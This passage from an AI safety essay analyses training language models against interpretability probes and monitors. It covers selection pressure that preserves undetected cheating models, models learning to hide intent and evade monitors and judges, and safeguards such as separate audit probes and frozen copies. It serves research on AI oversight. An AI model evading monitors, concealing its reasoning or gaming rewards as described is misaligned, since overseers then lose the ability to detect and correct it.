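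*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI took a similar position in 2025 in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, reporting that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. It recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. Both statements are about written reasoning, so they don't settle whether a company may put a probe's score into the reward.

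### Selection without gradients

Keeping a probe's score out of the reward does not fully protect the probe. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate models, 10 of which are bad because they cheat whenever they can. The team uses the probe to reject 8 of the bad models and none of the good ones. The probe missed the 2 bad models among the 12 that remain.

The team then trains the 12 survivors further to make them more capable. Suppose this turns 5 of the 10 good models bad, and the probe again catches four out of five new cases:

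| Stage | Good | Bad, probe detects | Bad, probe misses | Share of models that are bad | Share of bad models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| After the first selection | 10 | 0 | 2 | 17% | 0% |
| After further training | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% | 57% |
| After the second selection | 5 | 0 | 3 | 38% | 0% |

The team used the probe only to select models, not to compute gradients or rewards. Selection cut the share of bad models from 50% to 17% and later from 58% to 38%, but each time the probe detected none of the bad models that remained. If the team now deploys one of the remaining models with the same probe as its guardrail, a lack of detections adds no evidence of safety, because the team already used that evidence to choose the model.

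*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this process to natural selection. Interpretability tools remove the bad behaviours they catch, further training produces new ones, and the ones the tools miss accumulate over many rounds. Zvi quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad in which Frog shields the chain of thought from gradients and Toad objects that there is still selection pressure.

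Selection can also act through the training environment. If developers use a monitor to find loopholes and close only those, the loopholes it misses stay open. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it in practice. User ratings could have a similar effect if users see the reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning looks good.

Using a probe for a few decisions about which model to release puts far less selection pressure on it than using it as a reward. The team in the example used the probe 32 times, 20 in the first round and 12 in the second. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, each run scored 256 answers at each of 400 training steps, for a total of 102,400 scores.

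The risk also depends on what the team does after a warning. If it keeps training new candidates until one passes, the chance that it releases a bad model is 2 in 12, or 17%. If it picks one candidate at random and stops the project when the probe flags it, the chance is 2 in 20, or 10%. A team that finds out why the flagged models cheat and fixes the cause could lower the risk further, since the same cause may also have produced the cases the probe missed.

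### Does training spoil the signal?

Training a model against a probe often makes that probe less reliable if it is left unchanged, especially when gradients pass through its score. But a refitted probe recovered the concept in most of Fel and colleagues' settings, so the information usually remains in the activations even when the original probe no longer detects it well.

Leaving the probe out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working, because ordinary training can also change the activations it reads. The incentive to evade monitoring is also not limited to monitors that read internals. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still gives a higher average reward after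 penalties, training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get around, whatever kind of monitor enforces them.

Baum concludes that further training can make such an agent better at evasion and therefore less safe. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it. This weakens the case for treating activations as uniquely off-limits, since training on outputs alone, as Zvi recommends, can also teach a model to fool whatever judges the outputs. It is also a reason to keep at least one monitor that the model is never trained against.

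Reward models are a partial precedent for training against a probe. Many consist of a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, which makes them a kind of probe, and developers have trained against them for years without obvious damage to interpretability tools. But a reward model is normally separate from the model being trained, so the precedent applies more to a probe on a frozen copy than to one on the model as it changes.

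### Would anyone notice?

Developers can detect a spoiled probe by testing it on labelled examples. If a probe's miss rate rose from 2% to 10%, it would miss about 20 of 200 labelled harmful cases instead of about 4. But developers may skip this test because the model behaves well, as it did in the run by Wong and colleagues where false alarms damaged the probe.

To find new forms of cheating, someone also has to examine what the trained model writes. Wong and colleagues had a language model search for text features associated with monitoring failures. Among the cheating answers, the share with an explanation after the code was 5% in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with a language model as the judge. The share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they offer clues but not a full explanation.

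The search also depended on knowing which answers cheated, which researchers can check in a coding task by running hidden tests. Zvi's worry is strongest where no such check exists, as with subtle deception, because researchers then can't tell whether a drop in flagged answers means the model has become honest or has learned to evade the monitor.

### Would other signals remain?

McGrath's answer to the auditing problem is to "use one set of interpretability techniques to train, and a different set to test". Techniques used during training must take little compute because they run all the time, but developers need to audit a model thoroughly only once before deployment, so they can use slower methods. McGrath mentions automated agents that investigate a model's internals for a long time.

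McGrath also notes that this plan is limited because the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that defeats one may defeat others. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them to train the most advanced models.

Current evidence partly supports both sides. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, drift was concentrated near the probed layer, so a probe elsewhere in the model might still work. However, evasion of one language-model judge carried over to others. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another, so more computation at the audit stage doesn't reliably improve protection.

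Researchers also disagree about which form of training makes more probes fail. Training with gradients through one probe may break only that probe, while a reward penalty might teach the model to conceal more generally, which would defeat many probes. In Fel and colleagues' cheating task, refitted probes worked after either kind of training, but the cheating had nearly stopped, so the result doesn't rule out wider concealment in a model that continues to cheat.

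### What the safeguards protect and what they cost

Developers who want to train on a probe and still have a working guardrail can combine several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What can still fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probe for auditing | A check that training has not directly targeted | Blind spots shared with the training probe | New labelled data, and restraint in using the results |
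| Refitting after each update | Detection of a concept that has moved | Behaviour missing from the labelled examples | Fitting and testing again for every version |
| Dropping flagged answers | Activations, from the pull of a penalty | Cheating that the probe misses | Wasted answers |
| Scoring with a frozen copy | The score of any given text during training | Evasive wording, and drift in the deployed model | A second model must process the text |

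A separate probe helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If an audit probe catches 80% of bad models and its errors are independent, it will catch on average 1.6 of the 2 bad models left after the first selection. If it misses the same models as the first probe, it will catch neither. Training the two probes on different examples, labels and layers makes independent errors more likely. The team must avoid retraining the model until the audit probe flags nothing, because this would turn the probe into another selection tool.

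Refitting a probe takes little computation, but the effect depends on when you do it. A new probe fitted after training measures what the finished model still represents. Refitting the probe during training and penalising the model against each new version continually discourages the model from representing the concept along any direction that a linear probe can find. The model may then represent the concept nonlinearly, as one of Fel and colleagues' small networks did, but the language models that Libon and colleagues trained did not.

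If flagged answers are dropped, more answers are needed to keep the same number, and how many more depends on the probe's false positive rate. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, about 1.05 times as many are needed. At the 48% that Wong and colleagues measured in their medical task, about 1.9 times as many are needed.

A frozen copy can add little compute to training, because KL regularisation already requires a fixed reference model to process every answer. If the same model serves as the frozen copy, the probe can read its activations from that pass. Prasad and colleagues point out that the activations can even come from a different model than the one being trained. They chose the starting version of the same model so that the probes could later run on the trained version too.

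In deployment, no frozen copy of the model is already running, so the guardrail would need to run its own. For a model with 12 billion parameters, this would add about 24 billion operations per token, as many as the model itself needs, and eliminate the saving that motivated the guardrail.

A cascade could recover part of the saving by sending only doubtful cases to the frozen copy. Suppose a probe on the deployed model escalated 5.5% of the traffic, as in Anthropic's production system. If the escalated texts were of similar length to the rest, the copy would add about 5.5% of the model's computation instead of 100%. Developers would still have to refit and test the probe on the deployed model after each update.

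*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different use for the earlier version. Companies that train on interpretability tools would run their safety evaluations on the version from before that training, and would have to keep it as widely available as the new one. An audit of the earlier version is easier to trust because that version wasn't trained on the tools. However, the audit can't reveal problems that the later training introduced, and the company has to maintain and serve two models.
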